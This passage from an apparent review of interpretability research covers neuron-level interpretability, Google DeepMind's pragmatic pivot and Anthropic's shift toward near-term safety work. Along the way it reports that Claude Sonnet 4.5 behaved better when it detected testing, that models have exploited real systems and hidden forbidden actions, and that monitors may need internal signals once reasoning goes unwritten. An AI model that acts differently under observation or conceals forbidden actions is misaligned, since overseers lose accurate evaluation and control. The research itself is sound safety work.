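Others at Goodfire doubt that networks need to be taken apart. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers should study a model's neurons directly. The case for SAEs and similar tools rests on superposition. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition in an image model, now thinks they misread that circuit. It seemed to show a car feature stored across dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination.

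The image model's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata found 99–100% of its neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

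Much of what looks like a mixture of meanings in a neuron may have developed as one meaning extended to a related one. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A method that splits neurons into separate features would lose that history.

Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. A 2023 project at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used different tools on a different model, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure progress. testingthewaters notes, in a summary of a second Goodfire post on neurons, that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

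An MLP neuron is a natural unit because the nonlinearity acts on it separately. This argument is harder to apply to attention. In an ordinary head, single entries of a query or key are not natural units, because many different query and key matrices give the same attention scores. The whole head is a natural unit, but one head can have several unrelated behaviours, and some behaviours depend on several heads. Even if MLP neurons turn out to be interpretable, researchers may still need to decompose the QK and OV circuits.

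#### Working on practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, while partial understanding has already been useful. They can't rule out that the complete approach would work with more time. Their other reason for the change is that researchers easily fool themselves, so each project needs a task with a measurable result that bears on a real safety problem.

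The team's own work on SAEs is the main example. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error while using few features. They didn't know how small the error had to be before an SAE counted as a good account of the model. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

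In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for trying simple methods first and cites a success at Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's internal vectors, the rate rose to about 8%.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from work with a planned use, giving the example that Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can reduce risk substantially without a complete theory of intelligence.

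Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced many of the attention studies on Claude, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may have to examine its internal vectors. The team also investigates why models have exploited real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

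How much the choice between competing explanations matters depends on the practical goal. A monitor can use any internal signal that reliably accompanies bad behaviour, even if the signal doesn't cause it. But an investigation into causes has to distinguish between explanations. If a model hid a forbidden action, for example, the cause might be the wording of its instructions or a habit from training. These causes require different fixes, so investigators need an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.
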